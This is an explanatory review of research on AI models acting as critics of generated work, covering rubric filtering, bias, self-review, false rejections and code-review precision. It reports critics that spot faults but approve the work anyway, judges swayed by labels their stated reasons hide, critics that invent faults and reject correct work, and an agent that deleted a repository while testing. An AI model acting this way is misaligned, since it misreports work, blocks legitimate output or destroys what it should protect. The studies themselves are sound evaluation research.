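When a critic can answer only yes or no, its doubtful verdicts count as much as its clear ones. Researchers have tried removing unreliable criteria, giving doubtful verdicts less weight, and letting the critic decline to answer.

*CalibratedRubric* (2026) removes criteria on which critics often disagree. It scores each criterion as (1 + number of outputs on which all critics agree) / (2 + number of outputs). If three critics agree on 15 of 20 outputs, the criterion scores 16/22, or 0.73, and would be removed under the strictest threshold, 0.80. On one benchmark, this filtering raised agreement with human labels from 0.604 to 0.743, but the critics still gave positive verdicts more often than people did (55.6% to 62.9% of cases, compared with 47.1%). Filtering can also keep criteria on which the critics agree but are wrong, or remove important criteria because the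 critics disagree.

*Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* keeps every criterion but gives doubtful verdicts less weight. The critic answers the same question in six different wordings, and the majority answer becomes the verdict. Suppose five of the six answers are yes. The share of yes answers is 5/6, which is 1/6 away from a unanimous yes. The method then looks at N earlier judgments with known labels and counts how many were at least that far from the right answer. If n were, the verdict's weight, before scaling so that all the weights add up to 1, is

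(n + 1) / (N + 1).

With 500 such cases among 2,000 labelled judgments, the weight is 0.25. A unanimous verdict always gets a weight of 1, even if it is wrong. The method's mathematical guarantee limits how often a correct verdict gets a low weight, but not how often a wrong one gets a high weight.

The researchers measured how often the response that people preferred also scored best. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the critic, weighting raised accuracy from 63.3% to 69.8% on ResearchQA and from 78.0% to 80.2% on RubricBench. When a model wrote the RubricBench criteria, accuracy rose only from 50.1% to 51.5%, so weighting couldn't make up for poor criteria.

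A doubtful verdict on a safety rule may need a second look, though reducing a verdict's weight makes sense when ranking responses. The critic in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) searches the web when it is uncertain and leaves the case to a person if it remains uncertain. The threshold for giving a verdict is set using human-labelled examples so that, with high confidence, the error rate among its verdicts stays below a chosen limit. This guarantee applies only if new cases resemble the labelled ones. The method also judges whole answers rather than single criteria.

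High confidence does little to protect against errors that critics share. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* examined the 84 most confident errors that Jev, one of the two decision models, made on criteria with graded levels. Three language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with 50.3% expected if their errors were independent, so a second critic would have confirmed nearly all of these errors. Some of Jev's answers may be defensible, because the human raters disagreed on 62 of the 72 cases that had more than one rater.

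## How should the review be organised?

How well a model works as a critic depends on who wrote the work, what else the model sees, what tools it has and how its findings become a decision. The evidence favours a critic that works outside the generator's conversation and tests the work itself. There is also a strong case for computing the decision from the critic's findings, though it relies less on direct experiments.

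### One developer's critic for websites and applications

In 2026, a developer at Anthropic described spending several months getting Claude to design websites and build complete applications without human help. Agents that reviewed their own work confidently praised it, even when it was obviously mediocre. The problem was worst in design, where there is no definitive test of whether a layout is good.

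The developer had a separate agent review the work. That agent was still lenient, but making it sceptical was far easier than making a generator critical of its own work.

For websites, the developer replaced the question "Is this design beautiful?" with four criteria:

- Design quality: the colours, typography, layout and images form a coherent whole with a distinct mood.
- Originality: the design shows deliberate choices instead of templates and defaults. Purple gradients over white cards, a telltale sign of AI design, fail.
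- Craft: the spacing, contrast and typography are technically sound.
- Functionality: users can find the main actions and complete tasks without guessing.

The first two counted for more, because Claude already did well on the others. The developer also gave the critic scored examples with detailed breakdowns, which brought its judgments closer to the developer's and reduced drift between rounds. The critic used each live page in a browser, scored it, and sent its critique back to the generator, for 5 to 15 rounds.

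Scores generally rose, though the developer sometimes preferred a middle version to the last one. The generator also had the criteria, and even its first designs were better than those it made without them, so some of the improvement came before any criticism.

For complete applications, a third agent expanded a short request into a specification. Before each stage of coding, the generator and the critic agreed what "done" would mean and how to test it. One stage of a game-making application had 27 criteria for the level editor. The critic then clicked through the running application as a user would and scored its product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any score fell below its minimum, the stage failed and the generator received a detailed explanation.

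Early versions of this critic found real problems, then explained them away as unimportant and approved the work. They also tested superficially. The developer read the critic's logs for judgments that seemed wrong and revised the prompt to correct them. After several rounds, the critic graded reasonably but still missed small layout problems and bugs in deeply nested features.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026) tested successive versions of a prompt for a code critic. By the fourth version, the critic's accuracy in choosing the best of several attempts had risen from 57.9% to 67.4%, but a fifth, more detailed version did worse. A team that adds a rule for every mistake should therefore check that each revision helps.

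The developer had a single agent and the full system each build the game-making application. In the single agent's version, the game didn't respond to the player. In the full system's version, the game was playable, but that version cost more than 20 times as much to build. It's unclear how much of the improvement came from the critic, because the full system also had a planner and a much longer specification.

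When a stronger generator, Claude Opus 4.6, became available, the developer dropped the separate stages and moved the review to the end. The critic was no longer needed on tasks that the new model could do reliably alone, but it still helped with harder ones. In a music program, it found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button captured no sound.

This is one developer's account. It is good evidence that these failures happen and that the arrangement can work, but it includes no controlled comparison to show how much the scored examples, the agreement and the minimum scores each contributed.

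### Separate critics and self-review

In a larger comparison, *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 ways of checking a coding agent's work, using seven models and about 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks. Terminal-Bench covers command-line tasks, and SWE-bench Verified covers repairs to real software. The table shows the average change in the percentage of tasks solved, compared with adding no check.

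| Check when the generator tries to finish | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Generator re-reads its changes | +0.7 | +0.5 |
| Generator runs its work and checks the results | +2.6 to +4.8 | −0.5 to +4.1 |
| Generator is told that its work is incomplete | +2.1 to +6.0 | +4.1 to +6.2 |
| Separate critic reviews the work | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 |

The critic was a cheaper model, Qwen3.7-Plus, which started with a fresh context and ran its own tests. Together, the review and the revisions raised total costs by 13% to 25% on Terminal-Bench and by at most 4% on SWE-bench.

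In one task, MiniMax-M2.5 had to write a search pattern for dates in log lines that also contained an internet address. The pattern passed the model's own tests. The critic then tried a line with the date before the address, found that the pattern missed the date, and reported the example. The generator corrected the pattern.

In the third row's designs, the generator always received a message that a check had found its work incomplete, whether or not that was true. On SWE-bench, the best of these designs did almost as well as the best critic, though these designs raised costs by about half. Part of a critic's benefit may therefore come from making the generator keep working. The critic also differed from the self-checks in its model, context and instructions, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of separating the critic from the generator.

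A separate critic doesn't always help. In *Adversarial Review* (2026), a generator solved 77% of problems on a coding benchmark with one separate reviewer and 75% with two. Neither result differed from those for self-review or no review by more than noise. The paper suggests that a single reviewer may approve everything without checking, or raise many trivial points and miss the real fault.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of having a model review its work in the same conversation that produced it. Models wrote patches for real software problems and rated whether the patches were correct, and the software's tests showed which ones worked. When one working patch and one broken patch were picked at random, the working patch had the higher rating 99% of the time if the model rated patches in a new conversation, 92% if the rating was a follow-up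 question, and 89% if the model wrote and rated each patch in the same response. The drop occurred mainly because the models overrated broken patches.

In a related test with insecure patches, telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the patch made little difference. Starting a new conversation is therefore a simple way to avoid most of this bias. A team could easily miss the bias, because the follow-up format also scored 0.99 on patches by another model. To find it, the team has to test the critic on work from the same conversation.

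*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) also found that models corrected errors in text from outside but missed them in their own output. Adding "Wait" after a model's error led to more corrections, so the models often knew enough to notice the error.

The results are less clear for planted errors. In *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 programs and documents containing 150 planted errors. The study scored reviews by F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of findings that matched a planted error. Reviews in a fresh session scored 28.6% and reviews in the original session scored 27.1%, but the difference was not significant. A second review in the original session scored 21.7%, significantly worse than a review in a fresh session.

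Song first reported a clear advantage for fresh sessions over a single self-review, but the advantage disappeared after Song averaged several runs and excluded one with unreliable records. Reviewing in the original session may also have done little harm because the model was reviewing errors from separate sessions rather than mistakes it had just made.

Adding a review by a different model can catch more errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found that one fresh review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together caught 56.7% of the planted errors, while two by Claude caught 42.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, scored no higher than Claude. A critic from another model family also avoids the self-preference that GPT-5 showed toward its own programs, but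 it still has to be good at reviewing.

With good criteria, self-review can sometimes work nearly as well as external review. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026), agents that wrote a rubric for each subtask and scored themselves came within 0.84 percentage points of the success rate achieved with an external judge. Replacing those rubrics with one general rubric lowered the success rate by 4.49 points, so specific criteria made more difference in that system than an external judge did.

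### What to withhold from the critic

A new conversation can still contain information that biases the critic. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a score from an earlier review affects the next score. Eight models repeatedly scored the same 20 texts from 0 to 5, with a pass mark of 4. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and a random earlier score below 4.

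Seven of the eight models gave the same texts lower average scores when told of an earlier failure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed texts 22.3 percentage points less often, and GPT-4.1 passed them 14.4 points less often. Scores fell by an average of only 0.05 for code reviews, but by 0.28 to 0.34 for creative writing, factual answers and summaries. For one creative text, GPT-4.1's score fell by about the same amount whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9, so the model seems to have reacted mostly to being told that the text had failed.

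The researchers also had GPT-4.1 recheck whether real business messages complied with a policy. It corrected 21.6% of another model's wrong labels when the prompt left them out, and 11.3% when the prompt included them. On messages that the other model had labelled correctly, putting a false label in the prompt cut GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. A second review is therefore a weaker check on the first verdict when the reviewer is shown that verdict.

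Telling the critic to ignore the earlier result did not work reliably. This warning removed the average loss of accuracy on correctly labelled messages but did not reduce the drop in score on a summary. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made that drop larger. Kapetanovic and colleagues conclude that the direct safeguard is to leave the information out. The prompts included both an attempt number and the score, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

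Labels about a text's origin can also change a verdict. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six models choose between two factual answers or two stories. They gave the texts invented labels, such as "written in 1950" and "written in 2025", then swapped the labels. A model unaffected by the labels would choose the same text both times.

GPT-4o chose the first factual answer 30 percentage points more often when it was labelled 2025 than when it was labelled 1950. With stories, the difference for Claude 3 Haiku was 71 points. Neither model mentioned the date in its stated reasons. Models also tended to favour work attributed to older authors, educated authors, and humans rather than AI. An "educated" label shifted Qwen3's choices between stories by 74 points, though only 13% of its explanations mentioned education. Gender and ethnicity labels had no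 consistent effect.

Some models mentioned the date more often. On factual answers, it appeared in 46% of Gemma 3's explanations and 57% of Qwen3's, but their choices still shifted by 37 and 32 points. Reading a critic's reasons is therefore a poor way to detect this bias. A better test is to change the label and see whether the verdict changes. These models are old and were asked to give a short explanation after choosing, so newer critics that reason first may behave differently.

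It is less clear whether the critic should see the generator's own account of its work. Zhang and colleagues gave some critics only the task and the changes, and others a full record of the generator's reasoning and actions. The full record gave better results on Terminal-Bench but not consistently on SWE-bench, and it raised the critic's cost by 29% to 43%. On visual tasks, people preferred the results of reviews without the record. The researchers recommend giving critics only the task and the changes by default.

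The information to withhold therefore depends on what the critic has to decide:

| Information | Withhold it when | Provide it when |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier scores and verdicts | The critic is making a new judgment | A program compares the reviews afterwards |
| Faults found earlier | The review should be independent | The critic has to check whether a revision fixed them |
| The generator's reasoning and actions | Only the finished work matters | A criterion concerns the process, such as not opening private files |
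| Author, model and qualifications | The work should stand on its own | A criterion requires a qualified author |
| Date | Age is irrelevant | The work must be up to date |

The prompt should include the requirements if the critic has to check whether the work meets them. A reviewer who doesn't know that a report had to cover five countries can't tell that one is missing. In Song's experiment with several models, withholding the original request made no clear difference, but many of the planted errors were visible without it.

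### When to run, search or read

A critic can check a criterion by reading alone when the text contains the evidence, as with a missing definition or a contradiction between two paragraphs. It needs to run software to check what the software does, and to consult a source to check a fact outside the work. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, found that running code and searching were the most common uses of tools in a sample of 34 critics.

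In its guide to evaluating agents, Anthropic gives the example of a booking agent that reports "Your flight has been booked". A critic that only reads the conversation could accept this, so it should check whether the reservation exists in the database. Similarly, a critic of a research report should open the cited sources.

The critic in *Beyond Output Correctness* (2026) runs a search when an explanation contains a technical claim it can look up, such as how a standard library function behaves. It compares the claim with what it finds before giving a score, so the verdict depends less on the model's memory.

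A critic of visual work similarly needs to look at the displayed result. Zhang and colleagues had people compare applications and other visual work produced with and without a critic. They calculated the reviewed version's margin, which is the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. Requiring the critic to look at the displayed result raised this margin from 13.2 to 21.6 points when the critic had the generator's full record, and from 21.2 to 23.8 when it had only the changes. For moving images, the prompt required two screenshots taken at different times, because a single one can't show whether anything moves.

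A critic's tests have to match the criterion, because it can run something without testing what is relevant. *The Verification Horizon* found that its critic mostly tested individual functions and didn't check whether the whole program worked. In one of Zhang and colleagues' cases, an agent confirmed that a faster database query returned the right data but never checked whether it met the required speed.

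Tests can also damage the work. One agent deleted a repository to prepare for another test. This removed a required part of the system, so the task failed. Zhang and colleagues therefore told their critics to write test files in a temporary folder and never change the work. If a critic couldn't run an essential test, it had to report the requirement as unverified. A critic should do the same when it has no suitable tool. Claude couldn't hear the output of the music program, so it said little in its review about how the music sounded.

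### From findings to a decision

The early critic in Anthropic's account approved work after finding problems in it, so better fault detection alone would not have prevented those approvals. The same was true of many wrongful approvals in Shen and colleagues' code reviews. A fixed rule that turns findings into a verdict removes the step in which the critic can excuse a fault it has found.

A critic's overall verdict may also reflect things the rubric doesn't mention. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) describes a way to measure this, using a statistical model to predict a critic's overall verdicts from its scores on each criterion. In earlier work it cites, these scores explained 74% of the variation in verdicts for GPT-4o mini but only 10% for a version of DeepSeek-R1. The remaining variation could be random or could reflect a sensible consideration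 missing from the rubric, but a reader can't tell which from the scores.

The criterion scores can influence one another too. People who like one quality of a piece of work tend to rate its other qualities higher, which psychologists call the halo effect. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* cites related effects in AI critics as a reason to judge each criterion separately. Anthropic's guide likewise suggests using an isolated critic for each criterion, though that costs more.

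The rule can take several forms. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, adds up a critic's scores for each part of an answer and passes the answer if it earns at least 50 of 100 points. This suits an exam, where a strong argument can make up for a weak one. Anthropic's developer instead set a minimum for every criterion. An application that scores 9 for product depth, 9 for visual design, 8 for code quality and 3 for functionality averages 7.25, so it would pass if the rule required an average of 6, but fail if it required at least 5 on each criterion. Failing it is clearly better, because the application doesn't work.

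The rule also has to cover reviews that fail. Song found that 14 reviews had crashed, timed out or returned unreadable answers, and that the original analysis had counted them as reviews with no findings. A gate that approves anything without a reported fault would have approved the work in all 14 cases. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026) found three ways its review system could wrongly report success, and argues that a review counts only if the system can show that the critic received all the material and returned a usable response.

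A program could apply a rule like this one:

1. If the critic didn't receive everything or didn't give a usable answer for every criterion, record "not reviewed" and run the review again.
2. If the work breaks a required criterion and the evidence holds up, fail it.
3. If the critic couldn't assess a required criterion, send the work to a person.
4. Otherwise, pass the work and return any other findings as comments.

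The rubric's author should decide in advance which criteria are required, because a critic's own severity labels are a weak guide. In Song's study, reviewers from other model families labelled 70.0% of their correct findings "major" or "critical", but also 54.7% of the findings that matched no planted error. Some of these unmatched findings may have been real defects.

A computed decision can block good work, because errors add up across a long list of required criteria. The second step therefore checks the evidence before failing anything. An overall verdict can also work well. Zhang and colleagues' critics filled in a checklist but then judged the work as a whole, under instructions to approve only what their tests had demonstrated. The researchers did not compare this with a computed verdict. When a fixed rule gives a bad result, though, the team can see whether a finding or the rule was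 wrong, and correct it.

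## How do you tell a rigorous critic from one that invents faults?

A critic that rejects everything catches every defect, so a high catch rate doesn't show that a critic is rigorous. The test is whether it accepts good work and whether the faults it names are real.

### Longer prompts and false rejections

Jin and Chen had five models judge matched pairs of correct and buggy Python programs under three prompts. The first asked only for a yes or no. The second also asked for a short explanation. The third, the full prompt, asked for a verdict, followed by an explanation and corrected code if the answer was no. Most of the programs came from MBPP, a benchmark of short, basic programming tasks. The table shows GPT-4o's errors on MBPP.

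| Prompt | Buggy programs approved | Correct programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 19 (3.7%) | 184 (35.9%) |
| Verdict and explanation | 0 | about 380 (74.1%) |
| Verdict, explanation and fix | close to 0 | 451 (87.9%) |

The figure of 380 is calculated from the published percentage. Asking for an explanation eliminated the false approvals but roughly doubled the false rejections. Also asking for a fix added about 70 more false rejections, with no false approvals left to prevent.

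Compared with the shortest prompt, the longest therefore caused about 14 extra false rejections for each false approval it prevented. Half the programs in the test set were buggy. If only one in ten were buggy, the ratio would be about 126 to one.

The full prompt produced more false rejections than the verdict-only prompt for all five models on all three benchmarks, by varying amounts. On MBPP, Gemini 2.0 Flash's false rejection rate rose only from 34.7% to 39.6%. Asking for an explanation alone had mixed effects, and it cut Mistral Small 3.1's rate from 60.9% to 47.8%.

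The wording may be partly responsible. The later steps of the full prompt apply only to a program that the critic rejects, which may suggest that there is something to fix. Jin and Chen didn't test this explanation.

### The faults that critics invent

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for false rejections by their main complaint. In nearly half (48.2%), critics claimed that the program's logic was wrong, often without giving an input on which it would fail. In another 14.1%, they relied on an unstated requirement. For example, a critic might reject a function that returns the larger of two numbers because it doesn't check for text. Critics alleged mistakes at boundaries, such as stopping one step too early, in 13.2% of explanations and misread the requirement in 11.7%. Complaints about style, speed or rounding were rare.

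Critics of hardware designs invent similar faults. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) had 12 models review 114 matched pairs of correct and buggy modules in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. Eleven of the models approved at most 3.5% of the buggy modules, but the share of correct modules rejected ranged from 2% to 59%. Some critics misapplied the rules of Verilog or objected to legal constructs. Others demanded a timing or reset style that the specification didn't mention.

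A critic's explanation sometimes contradicts its verdict. Mahmud found 15 responses in which a model gave a verdict and then reasoned to the opposite one. Gemma 4, for instance, called a module correct and then explained that the module computed the wrong logical function. All 15 responses were correct when the output format put the reason before the verdict and the prompt instructed the model to trace the circuit step by step.

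Those two changes together raised accuracy by 11 to 16 percentage points for three models that normally gave short answers, mostly by reducing false rejections. When Mahmud tested the changes separately on the same models, putting the reason first raised accuracy by an average of 8 points, while asking for step-by-step tracing after the verdict lowered it by about 1 point. Accuracy changed little for models that already reasoned at length.

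This may help explain why asking for explanations helped so little in Jin and Chen's experiment. Their prompts asked for the explanation after the verdict, when it could no longer affect it. A team that wants reasons from a critic should ask for them before the verdict.

### Testing the critic's own fix

A critic that proposes a fix also provides a way to test its complaint. If the fixed program behaves exactly like the original, the complaint was probably empty. Jin and Chen built a filter on this idea. Whenever a critic rejects a program and supplies a fix, the filter runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra inputs written by GPT-4o. There are four possible results:

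- Both versions pass and give the same outputs. The fix was unnecessary, so the filter changes the verdict to approval.
- The original passes and the fix fails. The critic has broken a working program, so the filter also changes the verdict to approval.
- The original fails and the fix passes. The critic found a real fault, so the rejection stands.
- Both fail. The critic gets up to two more attempts, with the failed tests as feedback. If that settles nothing, the rejection stands.

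The filter cut the average false rejection rate across the five models from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, another set of short programming tasks. False approvals rose slightly in most cases, because some buggy programs pass a weak set of tests.

The filter can check a fix only as well as the available tests allow, and a team with thorough tests could run them on the program directly. The MBPP result is also less reliable than it looks. Farrag repeated the study and found that the published MBPP test code defined its checks but never ran them, so any program that loaded would pass.

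With repaired tests and newer critics, the filter reversed 62 of 195 false rejections. This lowered the false-rejection rate from 12.5% to 8.6%, while false approvals rose from 0.8% to 1.2%. Most reversals came from comparing the two versions on new inputs, which doesn't require a complete set of tests.

The comparison can also expose real bugs. In 82 cases, the fix and the supposedly correct original both ran but gave different outputs on some input. The fix's output matched the requirement in 57 of these cases, and the original's in only two. When the outputs differ, someone should check both against the requirement before dismissing the complaint.

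A fix still needs testing before anyone applies it. For programs that still counted as correct after rechecking, 28.9% of the proposed fixes failed the tests or didn't run.

### Newer models and corrected labels

The five models in the original study are more than a year old. In November 2026, Farrag gave the same programs and prompts to six newer models, including GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5. The table shows how the average false-rejection rate changed when the models changed, and then when the labels changed.

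| Critics and labels | Verdict only | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Original five models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Six newer models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Six newer models, labels checked with stronger tests | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Six newer models, disputed programs rechecked by hand or counterexample | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The last two rows also include Java programs. The full prompt still caused more false rejections, but far fewer than before. Under the original scoring, the newer critics rejected about a third as many supposedly correct programs as the older critics did, and many of those rejections were justified.

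Labels can be wrong, as in one MBPP task where the program must return the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. For an input of 5, the task's own example gives 4, but 4 factorial is 24, which isn't divisible by 5. A critic that rejects a program for returning 4 is right, but this counts as a false rejection under the original labels. Such labeling errors also count several times, because the 533 MBPP pairs cover only 91 different tasks.

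The lowest rates may be slightly too low. Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs that critics had rejected, so some defective programs that every critic approved probably still count as correct.

Over-criticism also depends on the model. With the labels from the third row, Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 18.6% of correct programs under the full prompt, while the more capable Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8%. In Mahmud's hardware test, Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected only 1.8% of correct modules, so a critic that is too strict on one task may not be on another.

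Letting a critic run code doesn't guarantee fewer invented faults. In Farrag's test, a coding agent using GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed 300 HumanEval programs. It approved none of the 157 buggy programs but rejected 26 of the 143 correct ones (18.2%). The agent ran commands in 171 of the reviews, and in 168 of those it replaced the program with its own fix and ran only the fix. Those runs could show that the fix worked, but not that the original program was broken.

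### Why some studies find leniency and others harshness

These results seem to contradict the study in which 14 critics approved most of the invalid feedback on student programs. None of those critics rejected more than 53.5% of the invalid feedback or more than 16.2% of the valid feedback. On MBPP, even with the shortest prompt, GPT-4o rejected 96.3% of the buggy programs and 35.9% of the correct ones. Both studies tested GPT-4o, so the choice of model can't fully explain the difference.

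Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, makes the results easier to compare. It separates a critic's ability to tell good work from bad from its readiness to reject. Let H be the share of defective outputs that the critic rejects and F the share of acceptable outputs that it rejects. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

where z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A larger d′ means the critic distinguishes good from bad work better. A negative c means it leans toward rejection, and a positive c means it leans toward approval. The table applies these formulas to the published error rates.

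| Critic and task | False approvals | False rejections | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient critic, student feedback | 75% | 4% | 1.08 | 1.21 |
| Jin and Chen's five models, verdict only | 11.5% | 41.9% | 1.40 | −0.50 |
| The same five models, full prompt | 7.9% | 60.7% | 1.14 | −0.84 |
| GPT-4.1, hardware | 1.8% | 58.8% | 1.87 | −1.16 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, hardware | 3.5% | 1.8% | 3.91 | 0.14 |
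| Farrag's six models, full prompt, rechecked labels | 0.8% | 5.9% | 3.97 | −0.42 |

The lenient critic and the five models under the full prompt have almost the same d′, so by this measure they were about equally good at telling good work from bad. When in doubt, the lenient critic tended to approve the work, while the five models tended to find fault with it. The newer critics avoid both problems mainly because they are much better at telling good work from bad. These comparisons are rough because some rows use averages and d′ also depends on how hard the task is.

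*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows that a critic's readiness to reject the same work can change. Five models acted as critics, checking restaurant recommendations against a user's requirements with customer reviews as evidence. The researchers varied how much detail the critics saw about the recommending assistant's supposed checks, and whether each review was labelled with its restaurant's name.

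The critics caught at least 99% of the bad recommendations on average, however detailed the account was. But in the most susceptible model, false rejections rose from 58% with no account to 96% with the most detailed one. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were barely affected. Longer accounts gave the critics more claims to verify, and some seem to have treated anything they couldn't confirm as wrong. Labelling the reviews reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

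The studies of student feedback and of code differ in at least four ways that could matter:

- **Task.** Jain and colleagues asked critics to judge comments about a program, while Jin and Chen asked them to judge the program itself. Redundant comments counted as valid, so a critic needed a definite error to justify rejection.
- **Prompt.** Jain and colleagues' prompt said that a teaching assistant had written the feedback, and its worked example shows a comment classified as valid. Jin and Chen's prompt cast the model as a senior engineer who specialises in code review, and its longest version asked for a fix.
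- **Type of defect.** Many of the invalid comments were plausible but wrong advice. The bugs were in short functions, where a fault is easier to trace. More than half of the different buggy MBPP programs didn't even compile.
- **Share of defective items.** About 7.6% of the feedback was invalid, while half of the programs were buggy.

The difference in the share of buggy programs probably explains less than it seems to. A critic that sees one program at a time doesn't know how many of the others are buggy, so the share can't directly affect its verdict.

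When a critic's complaints lead to revisions, the share of answers that were already right matters, because criticism of those can only do harm. In Snorkel AI's *The self-critique paradox* (2025), two models criticised and revised their own answers to 50 visual puzzles five times. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 98.1% to 56.9% on puzzles it had mostly got right, and rose from 0% to 60% on those it had got completely wrong. Some of this contrast is inevitable, because perfect scores can only fall and zero scores can only rise. The test was also small, and only three puzzles in the second group improved.

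The type of defect seems more important. Shen and colleagues' critics approved many wrong changes to Django, so critics of code can also be lenient when the change is part of a large system. But none of these differences clearly explains why critics accept bad advice about programs but reject programs that work. To find out, researchers could have the same critics judge both student programs and feedback on those programs, using neutral, trusting and suspicious prompts.

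### A protocol for testing a critic

A test should be able to expose both kinds of critic. The following steps need a few hundred outputs and some time from people who know the subject.

1. **Collect real faults.** Take defective outputs from the generator that the critic will review. In Mahmud's test, the critics missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 artificial ones in the same circuit designs. An artificial bug typically changed one visible symbol, while the real ones were part of code that another model had written to look right.
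2. **Add seeded faults.** Single edits that each break one criterion are easier to catch than real faults, but the tester knows exactly where they are and can cover rare, serious failures. Report the results for real and seeded faults separately.
3. **Include clean controls.** The best control is a corrected version of the same output, because the two then differ only in the fault. Have someone check the controls and the faults. Six of the 120 hardware pairs that Mahmud first assembled had "bugs" that were only quirks of the simulator, and they accounted for half of all the apparent misses.
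4. **Compare the critic with trivial ones.** One baseline approves everything and another rejects everything. If ten of 100 programs were buggy, GPT-4o with the full prompt would catch all or nearly all ten but reject about 79 of the 90 correct ones. That is only slightly better than rejecting them all.
5. **Report both error rates, with their uncertainty.** The coding agent that missed none of 157 bugs could still have a true miss rate of up to 2.4%. If it had missed none of 20, the upper limit would be about 16%.
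6. **Check the stated fault.** Count a catch only if the critic names a real defect. Record vague complaints and false ones separately.
7. **Set a cost for each error.** Do this before seeing the results, so that the preferred critic doesn't influence the costs.

The sixth step can change the result considerably. In Mahmud's test, Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74% of the buggy modules but correctly explained the fault in only 41%. In another case, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected a module with a faulty reset. Both blamed a legal piece of code and didn't mention the reset, so a developer who followed their advice would have left the bug in place.

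Another model can do most of this checking, but it needs testing too. In Mahmud's study, the two models that checked explanations agreed on 93% of them, but each favoured explanations from its own model family, so a person reviewed every explanation labelled false. Farrag's checkers correctly classified all 60 test explanations, of which 30 were genuine and 30 blamed an unchanged line of the same program.

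A critic may also find a real fault that the tester didn't know about. If the critic gives an input that it claims makes the program fail, the tester can run the program on that input. If the program fails, the label is wrong and the tester should correct it.

For the last step, let d be the share of defective outputs, A the cost of a false approval and R the cost of a false rejection. The average cost of the critic's errors per output is

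d × (1 − TNR) × A + (1 − d) × (1 − TPR) × R.

Suppose a fraction d of the work is faulty, approving a faulty piece costs A, and rejecting a sound one costs R. Approving everything then costs an average of d × A per piece, and rejecting everything costs (1 − d) × R. The critic is useful only if the average cost of its mistakes, plus the cost of running it, is below both. The value of d should come from real work, because the test set contains far more faults than usual.

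The comparison should also include the benefits of a longer review. At the lowest error rates in Farrag's study, and with ten buggy programs in every 100, both the verdict-only and the full prompt would catch about 9.9 of them. The full prompt would reject 5.3 correct programs instead of 3.3, but it would also supply 9.2 fixes that pass the tests. Those fixes may be worth two more false alarms to a developer who reads the review, but an automatic gate that uses only the verdict would gain almost nothing.

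### Precision and coverage in deployed code review

A critic that comments on code also has to decide which possible faults to mention. If it mentions more of them, it catches more bugs (higher recall), but usually a smaller share of its comments are correct (lower precision). OpenAI chose precision for its code reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues explain that developers stop using a slow or noisy tool, so the team accepted somewhat lower recall to earn their trust.

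They judge each comment by its expected value. Let P be the probability that the comment is correct, S the cost it saves if it is, V the cost of checking it and F the additional harm if it is a false alarm. The expected value is

P × S − V − (1 − P) × F.

The comment is worth posting if this is above zero, which means that

P > (V + F) / (S + F).

Suppose checking a comment takes five minutes and a false alarm wastes another ten. If catching a real bug now saves two hours later, the comment is worth posting when its chance of being correct is above 15/130, or about 12%. If catching it saves only six minutes, the chance must be above 15/16, or about 94%. A comment that would save only two minutes is never worth posting, even if it is certainly correct. OpenAI gives a similar example, a typo in someone's personal research notebook.

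A critic should therefore report serious bugs on fairly weak evidence and leave out most small ones, rather than apply a single confidence threshold to every comment. Trębacz and colleagues let developers use written instructions to choose how much the critic reports, from only the most critical and certain problems to as many findings as possible.

Better tools can improve both precision and coverage. GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it had access to the whole code repository and could run code than when it saw only the change. Training it specifically for code review helped further.

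In use, 52.7% of the reviewer's comments led the author to change the code. The figure was 46% for code written entirely by OpenAI's own coding agent. These figures measure precision only roughly, because an author may ignore a correct comment or make an unnecessary change to satisfy the reviewer.

Coverage is even harder to measure in use. OpenHands' *The Verification Stack* (2026) describes a review bot and measures its precision as the share of its suggestions that developers adopted, and its recall as the share of all adopted suggestions that came from the bot. A bug that neither the bot nor a person noticed doesn't appear in either figure. OpenAI's test of coverage has the same limit, because it used only bugs that people had already confirmed. Seeded faults can help, because the tester knows about all of them.

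Catching more real faults is sometimes more important than avoiding false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues accept more false alarms from the automatic checks they use in training, where no developer has to read each complaint. A critic used to detect a rare but disastrous fault may also need to catch as many real cases as possible, with a person checking the work it rejects.

### Correcting an observed pass rate

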